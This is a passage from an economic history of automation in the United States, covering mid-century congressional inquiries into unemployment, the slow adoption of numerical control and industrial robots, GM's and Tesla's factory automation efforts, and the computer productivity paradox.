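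Self-interest seems to explain the remedies people proposed much better than it explains their forecasts. Reuther wanted a guaranteed wage and a shorter week, and Diebold recommended the kind of redesign that companies hired consultants to plan. The forecasts shared a simpler source, the assumption that what machines could do in the best plants was causing national unemployment.

### The inquiries

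Congress started looking into automation while unemployment was still low. Early in 1955 the Joint Committee on the Economic Report, which saw rising industrial productivity as important, told a subcommittee to study how automation would affect employment and investment in the long run. By the time the hearings opened that October, newspapers and popular magazines were full of articles asking whether automation was a blessing or a curse. Over nine days the subcommittee heard more than twenty witnesses, including Reuther, Diebold, Snyder and the heads of General Electric and Studebaker-Packard. None of the witnesses, including the union leaders, opposed automation.

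The subcommittee concluded that automation would directly affect only a small part of the labour force, and that the repair shops, garages and salesrooms that grew up around mass-produced goods would probably create more jobs than the factories that built the machines. Its members worried most about a shortage of workers. Nearly every witness said that the country was running out of scientists, technicians and skilled tradesmen, and that the Soviet Union was training them faster. The subcommittee recommended no major economic legislation, because the Employment Act of 1946 already committed the government to keeping employment high.

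The Joint Committee on the Economic Report also warned that automation was arriving in prosperous times and that a serious recession could make the adjustment far more painful. The subcommittee promised to return to the subject regularly. In 1960 a successor subcommittee published *New Views on Automation*, in which many of the 1955 witnesses reconsidered their testimony. By then there had been a recession in 1957–58, and another was starting.

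By then Washington had grown more worried about automation. In the May 1961 address in which he proposed a Moon landing, President Kennedy also asked Congress for money to train or retrain several hundred thousand workers whose skills automation and industrial change had made obsolete. In 1963 Senator Jacob Javits and others proposed a presidential commission. Their resolution, printed in the Senate Committee on Labor and Public Welfare's *Nation's Manpower Revolution* (1964), called the readjustment of displaced workers a major national problem, "particularly in view of the current level of general unemployment". The sponsors wanted an inquiry into technology, but the unemployment rate, which depends on much besides technology, had made it urgent. McGee's *Confronting Automation* describes an "automation panic" that had spread through the press and the public by the mid-1960s.

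Johnson signed the bill creating the National Commission on Technology, Automation and Economic Progress in August 1964. Its fourteen members included Reuther and two other union presidents, several businessmen, the civil rights leader Whitney Young, the sociologist Daniel Bell and the economist Robert Solow. Snyder was also a member until he died in April 1965. His replacement, Thomas Watson of IBM, dissociated himself from every recommendation that involved computers because his company sold them. As the work began, Bell described the state of knowledge to the Detroit Free Press in a remark that Robinson quoted: "Nobody knows a damn thing about it". The Secretary of Labor, Willard Wirtz, told the paper he was currently convinced that automation made more jobs than it destroyed, but called this statement "barely rational".

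A year later the National Commission on Technology, Automation and Economic Progress rejected the Triple Revolution's claims. It found no evidence that the country was about to produce more than it could use or that paid work was becoming obsolete. It concluded that technical change had sped up without a sharp break, and it did not expect one in the next ten years. Two studies made for the Commission help explain why. Frank Lynn looked at twenty major innovations and found that the average time from basic discovery to commercial product had fallen from 37 years in the early twentieth century to 14 after 1945. Edwin Mansfield studied twelve innovations in four industries and found that it took 1 to 15 years for half the firms to follow the first adopter. Both samples are small and include only successful innovations. Even so, the Commission could reasonably conclude that any innovation that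 would matter economically by the mid-1970s was probably already visible.

The report is remembered for the phrase "technology eliminates jobs, not work", but the members still recommended that the government become an employer of last resort for people who could not find work and put a floor under family incomes. Reuther and two other union presidents signed the report but complained in a joint comment that it lacked urgency. Reuther had little reason to object to the diagnosis, which was close to the one he had been giving since 1954, that an economy which can produce more must also buy more.

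### What had happened by 1965

Robinson compared what people were saying in 1957 and 1958 with the figures for early 1965. The comparison below also includes the Commission's numbers.

| | What the pessimists expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment | 10 per cent in 1965 | Under 5 per cent early in 1965, 4.1 per cent at the end of the year |
| Factory production jobs | Steady disappearance | Up by more than a million in three years, but still 700,000 below the end of the Korean War |
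| Jobs lost | 40,000 a week, or about 2 million a year | An average of 187,000 a year in manufacturing from 1950 to 1960 |
| Growth in output per hour | A sharp acceleration | 3.6 per cent a year after 1960, against 3.1 per cent from 1947 to 1960 |

The second row shows that factory employment had grown strongly since 1961 but was still below its 1953 level, so both sides could honestly cite factory jobs as evidence.

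According to Robinson, Snyder's figure of 40,000 jobs a week had no reliable statistics behind it, but ordinary productivity growth produces almost the same number. About 70 million Americans had jobs in 1964, and output per hour in the whole economy had been growing by about 2.8 per cent a year since the war. If total output had stood still, employers would have needed 2.8 per cent fewer hours each year, equivalent to 1.96 million full jobs, or just under 38,000 a week. Whether or not Snyder worked it out this way, his figure is close to the number of jobs that productivity growth would eliminate in any normal year if nobody bought more.

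A better measure of what automation had *added* is the speed-up in the table, from 3.1 to 3.6 per cent. Half a percentage point of 70 million jobs is 350,000 a year, or fewer than 7,000 a week. Even that is probably too high, because output per hour tends to rise quickly in a recovery, when companies get more out of the staff they kept on through the slump.

The Commission set out the rest of the arithmetic. Unemployment holds steady only when

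*growth in output = growth in output per hour + growth in the labour force − the yearly fall in working hours*

However good or bad the machines are, unemployment rises if output grows more slowly than output per hour and the labour force combined, after allowing for shorter hours. For the next few years the members expected output per hour to rise by 2.8 per cent a year and the labour force by 1.9 per cent, with hours falling by a few tenths of a point. Output would therefore have to grow by more than 4 per cent a year to keep unemployment where it was, and the American economy had rarely grown faster than 3.5 per cent for long.

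The same calculation for the years when unemployment rose counts against the idea that automation was the cause. From 1953 to 1960 output grew by 2.4 per cent a year. The National Commission on Technology, Automation and Economic Progress calculated that an extra 0.4 of a point a year, or 2.8 per cent in all, would have stopped unemployment from rising. The labour force was growing by 1.5 per cent a year and hours were shortening slowly, so output per hour must have been growing by a little under 2 per cent a year, well below its postwar average. The Commission nevertheless wrote, rather carelessly, that productivity was rising faster than usual in the late 1950s.

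This doesn't completely rule out automation as a cause of unemployment. When sales are weak, factories run well below capacity but keep most of their staff, which lowers measured productivity, so some labour saving may have been hidden until sales picked up. But if a wave of automation had been putting people out of work in those years, output per hour should have shown some sign of it.

### Too few skills or too little spending?

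Economists who agreed that the extreme forecasts were wrong still disagreed about why unemployment had stayed above 5 per cent for so long. The president's Council of Economic Advisers thought people and companies weren't buying as much as the economy could produce, and that a tax cut would fix this. Charles Killingsworth of Michigan State University thought the cause was a change in the kind of labour employers wanted.

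Killingsworth made the case to a Senate subcommittee in September 1963. He argued that automation and other changes had shifted demand for labour from people with little schooling to people with a lot. He compared men's unemployment in 1950 and 1962, when the overall rate was about the same, and found that it had risen among the least educated and fallen among college graduates. If he was right, a tax cut would drive up wages and prices well before the national unemployment rate fell to the Council's target of 4 per cent, because employers would compete for the few educated workers still available while the unskilled stayed unemployed.

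The Council explained the education figures by arguing that when jobs are scarce, employers can be choosy and hire people with diplomas for work that doesn't need one. People without diplomas therefore suffer most in a slump and should gain most from a recovery. High unemployment among people who had left school early was thus consistent with either theory, but the two could be distinguished by what happened when spending rose.

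Ben Seligman, research director of the retail clerks' union, wrote in Commentary's *Automation and the State* that output had recently grown by as much as 6 per cent a year without creating jobs for the displaced, the young and the unskilled, who needed them most. He did not believe that the industries shedding workers, which were cars, steel, clothing and food processing, could expand their sales enough to take them back. He was right about the carmakers, whose payrolls in 1964 were still below those of 1955, but he was already out of date about factories as a whole, which had been adding production workers since about 1962.

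The tax cut of early 1964 was a rough test. Unemployment was 5.4 per cent at the time and fell to about 4 per cent within two years. The Commission took this as firm support for the demand explanation and blamed the earlier unemployment on "passive public policy". It was not entirely neutral, since one of its members, Solow, had worked on the Council's staff. But if machines had made several million people unemployable, a tax cut could not have put so many of them back to work so quickly.

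The boom was a weaker test than its admirers claimed. The government was also spending more on the war in Vietnam and drafting more young men, which took some of them out of the labour market. Killingsworth later argued that unemployment had fallen partly because of the draft and partly because officials counted people in certain training and work schemes as employed. Worries about inflation had already begun when the Commission reported, and rising prices with unemployment at about 4 per cent were roughly what Killingsworth had warned of. A tight labour market could also hide a mismatch between workers' skills and jobs, if employers hired people they would normally turn away and trained them on the job. The Commission said it could not confidently answer whether the demand for educated people was outrunning the supply. The reviewer in The New York Review of Books complained that the Commission's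 diagnosis nonetheless treated badly run budgets as practically the only thing that could go wrong.

Killingsworth's forecast for the 1960s was wrong on its main point, since unemployment fell to 4 per cent and kept falling. His underlying idea, that new technology may favour the educated, held up better. Economists returned to it when the pay gap between American graduates and everyone else widened in the 1980s, though by then the effect appeared more in wages than in unemployment.

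### The places that averages hid

The national unemployment rate can fall even while one town's economy collapses. If 200,000 coal miners lost their jobs on the same day, the unemployment rate in a labour force of 74 million would rise by less than 0.3 of a percentage point. In 1964 state unemployment rates ranged from 2.9 to 7.9 per cent. The national rate was 4.6 per cent for white workers and 9.8 per cent for all other workers. On average, 3.9 million people were unemployed at any one time that year, but 14.1 million were unemployed at some point, and between a third and a half of those 14.1 million had lost their jobs permanently or indefinitely.

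The 1955 subcommittee had already named some of the affected towns. Unemployment persisted in Altoona, Pennsylvania, a railway town, partly because railways were replacing steam engines with diesels, which need far less maintenance. Witnesses also said that automation in Detroit meant unemployment in South Bend, Indiana, where Studebaker built its cars. Automation can eliminate jobs at companies other than the ones that adopt it. Ford or General Motors could install transfer machines, cut its costs, sell more cars and keep its payroll steady, while a smaller competitor that had automated much less lost customers and laid people off. Studebaker stopped building cars in South Bend in December 1963. Its competitors' automation was only one of its troubles, and nobody can say how many of the job losses were due to it.

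Coal miners fared worse because they lived in places with little other work. Mining employment fell by 46 per cent between 1947 and 1954, partly because machines cut and loaded more of the coal and partly because railways and householders were switching to oil and gas. The Commission called Appalachia evidence of the country's failure to cope. In 1955 the Joint Committee on the Economic Report had urged comprehensive programmes for distressed areas, whatever the cause of the distress. Its chairman, Senator Paul Douglas of Illinois, spent the next six years trying to pass a law to help such areas. President Eisenhower vetoed two versions before Kennedy signed the third in 1961.

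The largest displacement took place on farms, which hardly came up in the debate over the automatic factory. From 1947 to 1964 output per hour in farming grew by 5.7 per cent a year but farm output by only 1.4 per cent, and the number of farmers and farm workers fell from 8.2 million to 4.8 million. Farming lost 200,000 people a year, slightly more than the number of jobs manufacturing was losing in the 1950s. Mechanical cotton pickers, combine harvesters and chemicals caused much of the decline. Most of the people who left farming with a good schooling found better work. Many others, a large number of them Black families from the South, moved to cities just as the semiskilled factory jobs they could have filled were becoming scarce. The National Commission on Technology, Automation and Economic Progress wrote that too many of them "exchanged rural poverty for an urban ghetto".

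## Why did numerical control and robots spread more slowly than their makers forecast?

A transfer machine is profitable only when a factory makes one design in huge numbers, which most factories don't do. In the mid-1980s, goods made in batches accounted for about three-quarters of American manufacturing by value, according to an essay in The New York Review of Books. Engineers offered factories that worked in batches machines that owners could reprogram for each new part. Numerical control, which steers a machine tool by coded instructions, went on sale in the mid-1950s. The first industrial robot started work in 1961.

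The makers of numerical control and robots expected both to spread quickly. In 1983, almost thirty years after numerical control came on the market, fewer than one in twenty American machine tools had it. In 1991 American factories had about 37,000 robots, less than half the lowest number that the robot makers' trade association had forecast for 1990.

### How a punched tape steers a cutter

On an ordinary milling machine, a machinist reads a drawing, clamps the metal to a table and turns handwheels to move it under the cutter. With numerical control, a programmer in an office uses the same drawing to write out every movement as numbers, then punches them into a paper tape. The machine reads one group of holes at a time. Its controller turns each group into electrical pulses, and for each pulse a motor moves the table a small fixed distance. Sensors measure the table's position so the controller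 can correct any error.

Drilling a row of holes this way takes only a few numbers per hole. Cutting a curve takes many more, because the early controllers moved the cutter in straight lines and the programmer had to break each curve into short ones. If the curve has radius *r* and the finished part may be off by at most *e*, each line can be no longer than about √(8*re*). For a radius of 10 inches and an error of a thousandth of an inch, that is 0.28 inches, so a quarter circle needs 56 lines. A wing part that curves in several directions needs thousands, and the programmer also had to correct for the width of the cutter, which in practice required a computer.

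Few private companies would have paid to develop numerically controlled machine tools in 1950, but the US Air Force wanted complicated aircraft parts in small numbers and could afford it. Lecture notes on Noble's *Social Choice in Machine Design* put the military's spending on development alone at $62 million. According to *Programmable Automation Industries*, a chapter of a 1984 report by the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised Congress on technical questions, the Air Force worked on the machines with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) from 1949 to 1959, and the Defense Department required its main aerospace contractors to use them. The early orders were therefore weak evidence that companies would buy the machines with their own money.

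### Fewer than one machine in twenty

By the early 1960s people in the trade expected numerical control to spread wherever anyone cut metal, and some thought it seriously threatened job growth for machine operators. Hunt and Hunt (1983) compared that expectation with sales records in *Human Resource Implications of Robotics*, a study for the Upjohn Institute. American companies had about 8,100 numerically controlled machine tools in 1965 and 73,000 in 1981. The number grew about 15 per cent a year, but from a tiny base, and shipments fell in seven of those sixteen years. According to OTA, numerically controlled tools made up 2 per cent of all machine tools in use in 1978 and 4.7 per cent in 1983.

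Someone selling the machines could have given a much more impressive figure. Tchijov (1987), in *CIM Diffusion*, a study of American metalworking from a research institute in Austria, found that numerically controlled machines made up about 45 per cent of the value of new machine tools but only 6 per cent of their number. The two figures fit together because the average numerically controlled metal-cutting machine cost about 13 times as much as the average ordinary one. If *u* is the share of units and *p* the price ratio, then

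*share of value = pu ÷ (pu + 1 − u)*

With *p* = 13 and *u* = 0.06, this gives 0.78 ÷ 1.72, or 45 per cent. So the new technology could account for almost half of the spending in the market but only about one in seventeen machines sold.

The price ratio also helps to explain why numerical control was more common on some types of machine than on others. For lathes the ratio fell from 10 in the early 1970s to 4 in 1985, and by then about 35 per cent of new lathes, by number, had numerical control. An ordinary drilling machine cost only about $4,000, so a controller was expensive relative to the machine, and in the early 1980s only about 1.5 per cent of new drilling machines had one.

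Machine tools last for decades, so even a fast rise in sales of numerically controlled ones takes a long time to change what is on the factory floor. Of the machine tools less than five years old in 1983, 17 per cent had numerical control, compared with 6 per cent of those five to nine years old and under 1 per cent of those twenty years or older, which according to OTA were about a third of the total. An owner who has already paid for a lathe keeps it as long as it covers its running costs, while a new one has to earn back its whole price. Suppose companies start with no numerically controlled machine tools and replace 4 per cent of their machines each year, and 17 per cent of the replacements have numerical control. After ten years they will have replaced about a third of their machines, and fewer than 6 per cent of the total will have numerical control.

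Batch size also limited the market. In a December 1984 letter to The New York Review of Books, B. Kuttner, who ran a tool and die company in Ann Arbor, wrote that numerical control suited runs of about 50 to 2,000 parts. Skilled hand work was still profitable for smaller runs, and a special-purpose machine was cheaper for larger ones. Companies with suitable work did not always consider the machines. Hunt and Hunt cite a 1978 survey of small machine shops that looked like natural customers for numerical control but had not bought it. More than 72 per cent of them had never evaluated it.

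American makers were partly to blame for the slow spread of numerical control in the United States. In the 1970s they had plenty of orders from big customers and neglected small ones, whom they thought unreliable and technically unsophisticated. Japanese makers concentrated on a few small, standard models. About two-thirds of the numerically controlled machines in Japan went to small and medium-sized companies, and by the early 1980s Japanese makers dominated the American market for small lathes and machining centres (machines that change their own tools and combine several kinds of cutting). Some of the customers American makers had neglected bought as soon as they were offered a cheaper machine, so the limits of the technology don't fully explain the slow spread.

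### Did the tape replace the machinist?

David Noble, a historian of technology, argued in *Forces of Production* (1984) that numerical control beat a rival method, record-playback, for reasons other than being better or cheaper. General Electric developed record-playback in 1946 and 1947. A machinist made the first part by hand while the machine recorded the movements, which it then repeated. General Electric had just been through the largest strike in its history, and according to the notes on Noble's article, its managers saw record-playback's dependence on the machinist as a defect. Numerical control let them move planning into an office, out of the union's reach.

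Noble thought that separating programming from machining failed to achieve its own aims. The engineers had assumed that the programs would be trivial to write because they did not know how much machinists knew. A tape records where the cutter should go, but not that a casting has a hard spot or that a tool is starting to go blunt. A machinist notices these problems from the sound, the vibration or the look of the chips and slows the cut. A summary of Noble's work on the book-exchange site PaperBackSwap describes angry machinists who felt that managers had disregarded their knowledge, and who sat back and watched the programmed machines go wrong.

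Kuttner disagreed with Noble about almost everything, but he had never seen a shop change over successfully without an experienced machinist in charge. Most companies in Kuttner's trade had fewer than ten employees, and he thought it made no sense to say that their owners were buying machines to break the power of the shop floor. The machinist in such a shop usually wrote the program as well, which Kuttner called "the opposite of deskilling". James Fallows, the journalist who had reviewed Noble's book, replied that the book was a mixture of the masterful and the overstated. He admired the history but doubted that automation must always oppress and deskill workers.

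Fallows also challenged Kuttner's claim that job shops had about 90 per cent of the machines. A 1983 survey by the trade magazine American Machinist found that plants with more than a hundred employees had 60 per cent of all machine tools and also 60 per cent of those with numerical control. Kuttner was wrong about where most of the machines were. But smaller plants had the other 40 per cent of both, so by then numerical control was no longer used mainly by the aerospace companies that Noble had studied.

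Record-playback, Noble's alternative, also had a technical limit. It could repeat only what a machinist had already cut by hand, and the Air Force wanted shapes that were very hard to cut that way. Whether ordinary factories would have done better with this cheaper machine is unknown, because nobody spent comparable sums on developing it. Managers' wish for control does not explain slow adoption well, because if it had been strong enough to drive purchases, big unionised companies should have bought far more of the machines than they did. Noble's evidence that the tape did not remove the need for skill explains more. An owner who had to pay for a programmer and a computer as well as a machinist saved much less than the sales brochures implied.

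### The first robots and the forecasts for 1990

The industrial robot began with a similar idea about how much factory work was simple. George Devol, an engineer, had worked out how to control a mechanical arm with computer components. At a party in 1956, he told another engineer, Joseph Engelberger, that half the people in factories were just "putting and taking". Engelberger founded a company, Unimation, to sell the arm. Its first Unimate went to General Motors (GM) in 1961, where the early robots took red-hot parts out of die-casting machines. An operator could change the arm's sequence of movements by reprogramming it.

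In the late 1950s Engelberger showed the specifications for his robot to Delmar Harder, who had set up Ford's Automation Department. "We could use two thousand of them tomorrow," Harder said. But by 1964 Unimation had sold no more than thirty in total. The early robots cost $40,000 to $100,000 each and about $6 an hour to run, which was hardly less than a worker cost. Unimation had sold 200 by 1970 and first made a profit in 1975.

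Robot sales rose sharply at the end of the 1970s, when carmakers bought robots for spot welding, and the forecasts rose too. Among those Hunt and Hunt collected, one pair of futurists expected 1.5 million robot technicians by 1990. Newsweek reported an estimate that 800,000 people would be making robots by then, more than the whole American motor industry employed at the time. According to *Robots Coming Fast*, a newspaper column by the consumer campaigner Nader, an executive of Republic Steel reportedly thought that 75 per cent of factory jobs could go to robots before the end of the century.

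Robert Ayres and Steven Miller of Carnegie Mellon University made more careful forecasts, which journalists misread. They asked 16 companies that used robots which jobs a robot could do, and estimated that the robots then on sale could in theory replace about a million machine operators. Later robots with simple sensing could replace about three million more. They thought these replacements would take at least twenty years. They also thought it conceivable that robots would replace almost all factory operators by 2025. That year has passed, and American factories still employ more than eight million production workers.

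People who sold robots or advised investors in them found the press coverage embarrassing. Their own forecasts were much lower than those in the press, though still too high. The table shows the forecasts that Hunt and Hunt gathered from the trade association, two stockbrokers' analysts, a panel of engineers and Engelberger, along with Hunt and Hunt's own range.

| Forecaster | Robots in the United States by 1990 |
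|---|---|
| Hunt and Hunt, with slow and fast economic growth | 50,000 to 100,000 |
| Robot Institute of America, the trade association | 75,000 to 100,000 |
| Paul Aron, Daiwa Securities | 94,000 to 95,000 |
| Laura Conigliaro, Prudential-Bache | 122,000 |
| Panel of engineers polled by the University of Michigan | 150,000 |
| Joseph Engelberger, Unimation | 150,000 |

The robot count was 37,000 in September 1991, according to *U.S. Playing Catch-Up in the Robotics Race* (1991), an Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times. Sales forecasts were also too high. Conigliaro had expected sales of over $2 billion in 1990, in 1980 dollars, but American robot companies took orders worth $517 million that year.

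Hunt and Hunt had seen that such forecasts depended heavily on the assumed growth rate. About 7,000 robots were at work at the end of 1982. Growth of 30 per cent a year would raise that to about 55,000 by 1990, and growth of 40 per cent to about 100,000. They had also worked out how fast earlier machines had spread. Even the number of computers had grown by only about 25 per cent a year, and numerical control by about 15. At those rates there would be about 42,000 or 21,000 robots by 1990, and the actual number fell between the two. Hunt and Hunt used the comparison to show that other people's forecasts were too high, but still assumed growth of 30 to 40 per cent themselves.

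OTA reported industry forecasts that sales of all programmable automation would rise from under $5 billion to between $20 billion and $30 billion by 1990, but it also described a persistent mismatch between what makers offered and what customers were willing and able to use. Some buyers had abandoned their robots. In a companion chapter, *Effects of Programmable Automation on Employment*, OTA concluded that the change in employment "will not be precipitous" and would be greater in the 1990s than in the 1980s. That prediction proved much more accurate than the sales forecasts.

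### General Motors buys the future

GM took the robot forecasts more seriously than any other customer. It lost $763 million in 1980, only the second loss in its history, while Toyota and Nissan were taking its customers. Many American car executives thought that the Japanese could sell small cars more cheaply because they paid lower wages, and that machines could close the gap. Armstrong and Shah write in *A Smarter Strategy for Using Robots* that Roger Smith, who became chairman in 1981, came back from a visit to a Toyota factory convinced that GM had to automate. In 1982 GM announced a "factory of the future" at Saginaw, Michigan, with 4,000 robots, when the whole company had fewer than 2,000.

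Estimates of GM's spending in the 1980s range from the $40 billion capital programme described by Assembly Magazine to nearly $45 billion in Tuck School of Business' *Why Smart Executives Fail*. University of Texas web pages on GM's automation put it at $42 billion between 1980 and 1987. Robots accounted for only a small part of this spending, though people often quote these sums as their price. William Tanner and William Adolfson, consultants to the US Department of Transportation, estimated that a welding system with twelve robots cost $2.5 million, or about $208,000 per robot including conveyors, controls and installation. At that price, the roughly 5,000 robots GM had in 1985 cost about $1 billion, or 2.5 per cent of the $42 billion. The rest went on new factories, old factories and new models.

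In 1982, GM planned to have 5,000 robots by 1985 and 14,000 by 1990. It met the 1985 target but had trouble running the robots.

GM's Hamtramck plant, built on the site of a demolished Detroit neighbourhood called Poletown, opened in 1985. It cost $500 million and had 260 robots and 50 driverless vehicles for carrying parts, according to the University of Texas' *GM's Plants*. IndustryWeek's *IW Best Plants Profile* (1991) summarises the problems that Maryann Keller, a Wall Street car industry analyst, described in her book *Rude Awakening*. Painting robots sprayed each other instead of the cars. Lines stopped for hours while technicians searched for software faults, and computers sent wrong instructions, so cars got the wrong body parts. The University of Texas' *Results* adds that robots smashed into car bodies and that the driverless vehicles often broke down. The monitoring computers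 also produced more data than the workers had time to read, so nobody could make the adjustments in time.

Each of these machines had worked elsewhere, but at Hamtramck GM put them together in a new building, with new software, and tried to learn to run them all at once. Caterpillar had already had this problem on a smaller scale. It bought one of the first integrated machining systems in 1971 and needed four years to make it work at all. For several years after that, the system was out of order 60 to 80 per cent of the time. The difficulty also hurt robot makers, whose customers needed so much help that in 1982 the industry had costs of about $500 million on sales of about $200 million.

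After about six years of work by GM, Hamtramck had improved enough for IndustryWeek to name it one of the country's best plants in 1991. Under Smith, GM's share of the American car market fell from 48 to 36 per cent. The robots were not a major cause of that decline, but they did not prevent it.

### The plant with fewer robots

GM tried the opposite approach at its plant in Fremont, California, which it had closed in 1982. A regional official of the workers' union, the UAW, later said that people considered them the worst workforce in the American car industry and that they had earned the reputation, according to Autoblog's *This is How Toyota Taught GM How To Build Cars*. In 1984 GM reopened the plant as a joint venture with Toyota, which rehired many of the same people and ran the plant without filling it with new technology. Toyota cut the number of job classifications, put workers in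 teams and gave them more power to stop the line when they saw a fault, according to University of Texas' *Failure Reasons*.

Fremont became one of the most productive car plants in the country. In *The Machine That Changed the World* (1990), James Womack, Daniel Jones and Daniel Roos reported that it needed 19 hours of labour to assemble a car, compared with 31 at GM's older plant in Framingham, Massachusetts. Since Framingham was not highly automated either, the difference came mostly from how Toyota organised the work and designed the car.

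Fremont and Hamtramck are harder to compare directly. Fremont built a small, simple car that Toyota already knew how to make, while Hamtramck built several large luxury models that sold poorly, which would have left any factory short of work. Fremont's workers had also just spent two years without jobs there, so they had good reason to make the new system succeed. The comparison still undermines Smith's diagnosis, because the same company, in the same country and with the same union, could build cars with far less labour without many more machines. It does not prove that robots were a waste of money.

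### Why a robot paid in one factory and not in another

GM at least had wages high enough to justify a robot. Tanner and Adolfson priced a machine-loading robot at $55,000 but the whole installation at $125,000, including design, grippers, conveyors, safety fences, training and lost production. If the robot replaces one worker on each shift, a carmaker that runs two shifts and pays $40,000 a year per worker, including benefits, recovers the $125,000 in about 19 months. A small shop that runs one shift and pays $15,000 needs more than eight years, even if the robot costs nothing to run. These wages are illustrative, but they show why the car industry bought 40 per cent or more of all American robots while most other manufacturers bought hardly any.

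The same reasoning may explain part of the gap with Japan, which had 176,000 robots in 1991, though Japanese counts had often included simpler machines. An analyst at the US Commerce Department told the Associated Press that labour was scarcer and more expensive in Japan and Germany. The department's Bureau of Export Administration (BXA) similarly found, in its *National Security Assessment of the U.S. Robotics Industry*, that the United States had plenty of unskilled and semi-skilled workers who cost less than robots. American factories also had older machinery that was hard to connect to a robot, and the early American robots were often too complicated. BXA also blamed the unions for a historical bias against automation. The UAW's spokesman disagreed, telling the Associated Press that the union had dealt with robots for twenty years and that its tradespeople often installed them.

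Makers sold robots on the promise that a factory could reprogram them when the product changed. Hunt and Hunt found that few users did this. Most robots repeated one program in mass-production plants, as a cheaper substitute for special-purpose machinery. Batch producers, who were supposed to benefit most, had hardly begun to use them. Ford's trouble with model changes on its transfer lines had been the argument for flexible machines, but even a reprogrammable robot came with grippers, fixtures and conveyors that fitted only one part.

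Robots of the time also had no senses, so they could not adjust when a part arrived slightly out of place. They worked well for spot welding car bodies, which the assembly line held in the same position each time, but were much less suited to assembly, which employed the most people. GM's plan to go from 17 assembly robots in 1980 to 5,000 in 1990 depended on solving this problem, and three-quarters of the robots were to be added after 1985. Researchers in the mid-1980s thought they were close to building a robot that could pick one part out of a bin of mixed parts, but their existing systems were slow and unreliable.

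### Tesla's conveyor belts

Thirty years later, Tesla ran into the same awkward tasks in the same building, the Fremont plant, which it had taken over in 2010 after GM and Toyota left. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, planned to assemble the new Model 3 with an unusual amount of automation and promised 5,000 cars a week by the end of 2017. Tesla made about 2,400 in the entire last quarter of that year.

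In April 2018 Musk wrote that "excessive automation at Tesla was a mistake", that the mistake was his, and that "humans are underrated". He told CBS News that the company had removed a complicated network of conveyor belts that did not work. Tesla gave people jobs it had meant for machines and built an extra assembly line in a large tent beside the factory. It reached 5,000 cars in a week at the end of June.

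Musk told investors that Tesla had built a robot to lay fibreglass mats on top of the battery pack, but it kept failing to pick them up because soft material doesn't hold its shape. The engineers eventually asked what the mats were for, tested a car without them, heard no difference and got rid of both the mats and the robot. Tesla kept its robots for welding and painting car bodies, work that robots were already doing in the 1980s.

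### How common robots are now

The number of robots in the United States eventually reached the range Hunt and Hunt forecast for 1990. WardsAuto's *Record robot sales* (1995) gives the trade association's count as 53,000 at the end of 1994, so the number reached the bottom of the range about four years late. Assembly Magazine's *Robotics industry had a record 2005* reports 158,000. If the number grew by the same percentage each year between those counts, it passed 100,000, the top of the range, in about 2001. By early 2016 it was more than 260,000, according to ForexLive's *Robotic Industries Association reports on robot orders*.

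Robots per worker is a better measure of adoption than the total number of robots. In 1991 American factories had about two robots for every thousand employees. In 2023 they had about 30, and South Korean factories had about 100, according to the International Federation of Robotics, an industry association. These averages cover very different factories. A car body shop may have hundreds of robots, while many small manufacturers have none.

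GM is still trying to automate assembly at its Hamtramck plant, which now builds electric vehicles under the name Factory Zero. In 2026 it installed about 50 robot arms there to help attach parts to vehicles on the assembly line, according to Slashdot's *GM Installs Robots At Flagship EV Factory After Laying Off 1,300 Workers*, which quotes the technology site Ars Technica. *Robots Cause a Ruckus in the Motor City* (Weber, 2026) describes them as collaborative robots, which are designed to work near people. The union objected because 1,300 of the plant's workers were still out of work after a layoff that GM had called temporary.

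## Why did computers take so long to appear in the productivity statistics?

Most American businesses bought computers, unlike robots, which most manufacturers never bought. In one sample cited by The New York Review of Books, the share of businesses investing in computers rose from about 40 per cent in 1977 to more than 80 per cent in the 1990s. The puzzle with numerical control had been slow sales, but with computers it was that the country's output per hour was growing more slowly than before even though companies were buying the machines.

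Robert Solow, who had sat on the automation commission of the 1960s, wrote in a 1987 book review, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Stand-Up Economist's *Solow's computer age quote a definitive citation* traces the line to the New York Times Book Review of 12 July, and adds that the similarly named magazine often credited with it had no issue that day. Economists came to call Solow's observation the productivity paradox.

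Triplett (1998) reports in *The Solow Productivity Paradox* that labour productivity in the United States grew by 2.9 per cent a year from 1948 to 1973 and by 1.1 per cent a year afterwards. Output per hour doubles in about 24 years at the first rate and in about 63 at the second. Growth in multifactor productivity, the part of output growth left after counting the growth of labour and capital, slowed from 1.9 per cent a year to 0.2. Most other rich countries had similar slowdowns.

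Productivity growth fell in 1973, when few offices had a computer, so economists had to explain both why growth had slowed and why computers hadn't revived it. Zvi Griliches, a Harvard economist who studied productivity measurement for much of his career, said the slowdown was "a problem, but not a computer problem". A few economists did blame computers, arguing that companies lost output in the 1970s while they learned to use them, but that view remained controversial.

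### What companies expected and what they spent

Makers of office equipment had promised a paperless office that would need fewer typists and filing clerks. By the 1990s, one consultant expected the "information superhighway" to be the greatest source of growth for the next twenty years, and *Computers and Productivity in the Information Economy* mentions observers who thought computers would end the business cycle.

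Companies' investment in computers rose from $2.7 billion in 1970 to $47 billion in 1993, according to figures in the discussion of *Computers and Output Growth Revisited* (Oliner and Sichel, 1994). Government statisticians group computers with telephone equipment, copiers and scientific instruments as information equipment. Spending on the whole group rose from $14.3 billion to $151.5 billion over the same period. The 1993 total was more than 1.5 times what companies spent on industrial machinery that year.

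Computing power grew far more than spending on computers because computing kept getting cheaper. Statisticians measure this by estimating what buyers pay for extra speed and memory and adjusting each new machine's price for the improvement. Triplett estimated that the price of computing power had fallen more than two-thousandfold in about 45 years.

These falling prices make it easy to exaggerate computers' share of the economy. In 1993 computers made up 7.6 per cent of American business investment in equipment and buildings. Valued at 1987 prices, the same purchases made up 17.8 per cent, because each 1993 computer then counts at the much higher price its power would have cost six years earlier. Oliner and Sichel point out that the choice of base year can produce almost any share.

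### How economists count what a machine adds

Solow had himself set out the standard method, growth accounting, in 1957. It splits the growth of output into a contribution from each input and a remainder:

*output growth = (c × growth of computers) + (k × growth of other capital) + (l × growth of labour) + growth of multifactor productivity*

Here *c*, *k* and *l* are the shares of total income that go to computers, other capital and labour, and they add up to one.

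A single company shows why the formula uses income shares. Suppose it produces $100 million a year and its computers cost $1 million a year to own, so their share is 1 per cent. It then adds 25 per cent more computers, which cost another $250,000 a year. If the company buys sensibly, it stops when the last machine earns only what it costs, so output rises by about $250,000, or 0.25 per cent. The formula gives the same result, since 0.01 × 25 per cent = 0.25 percentage points. By contrast, capital other than computers earned about 29 per cent of income between 1970 and 1992, so it added about one percentage point to annual growth even though it grew by only 3.4 per cent a year.

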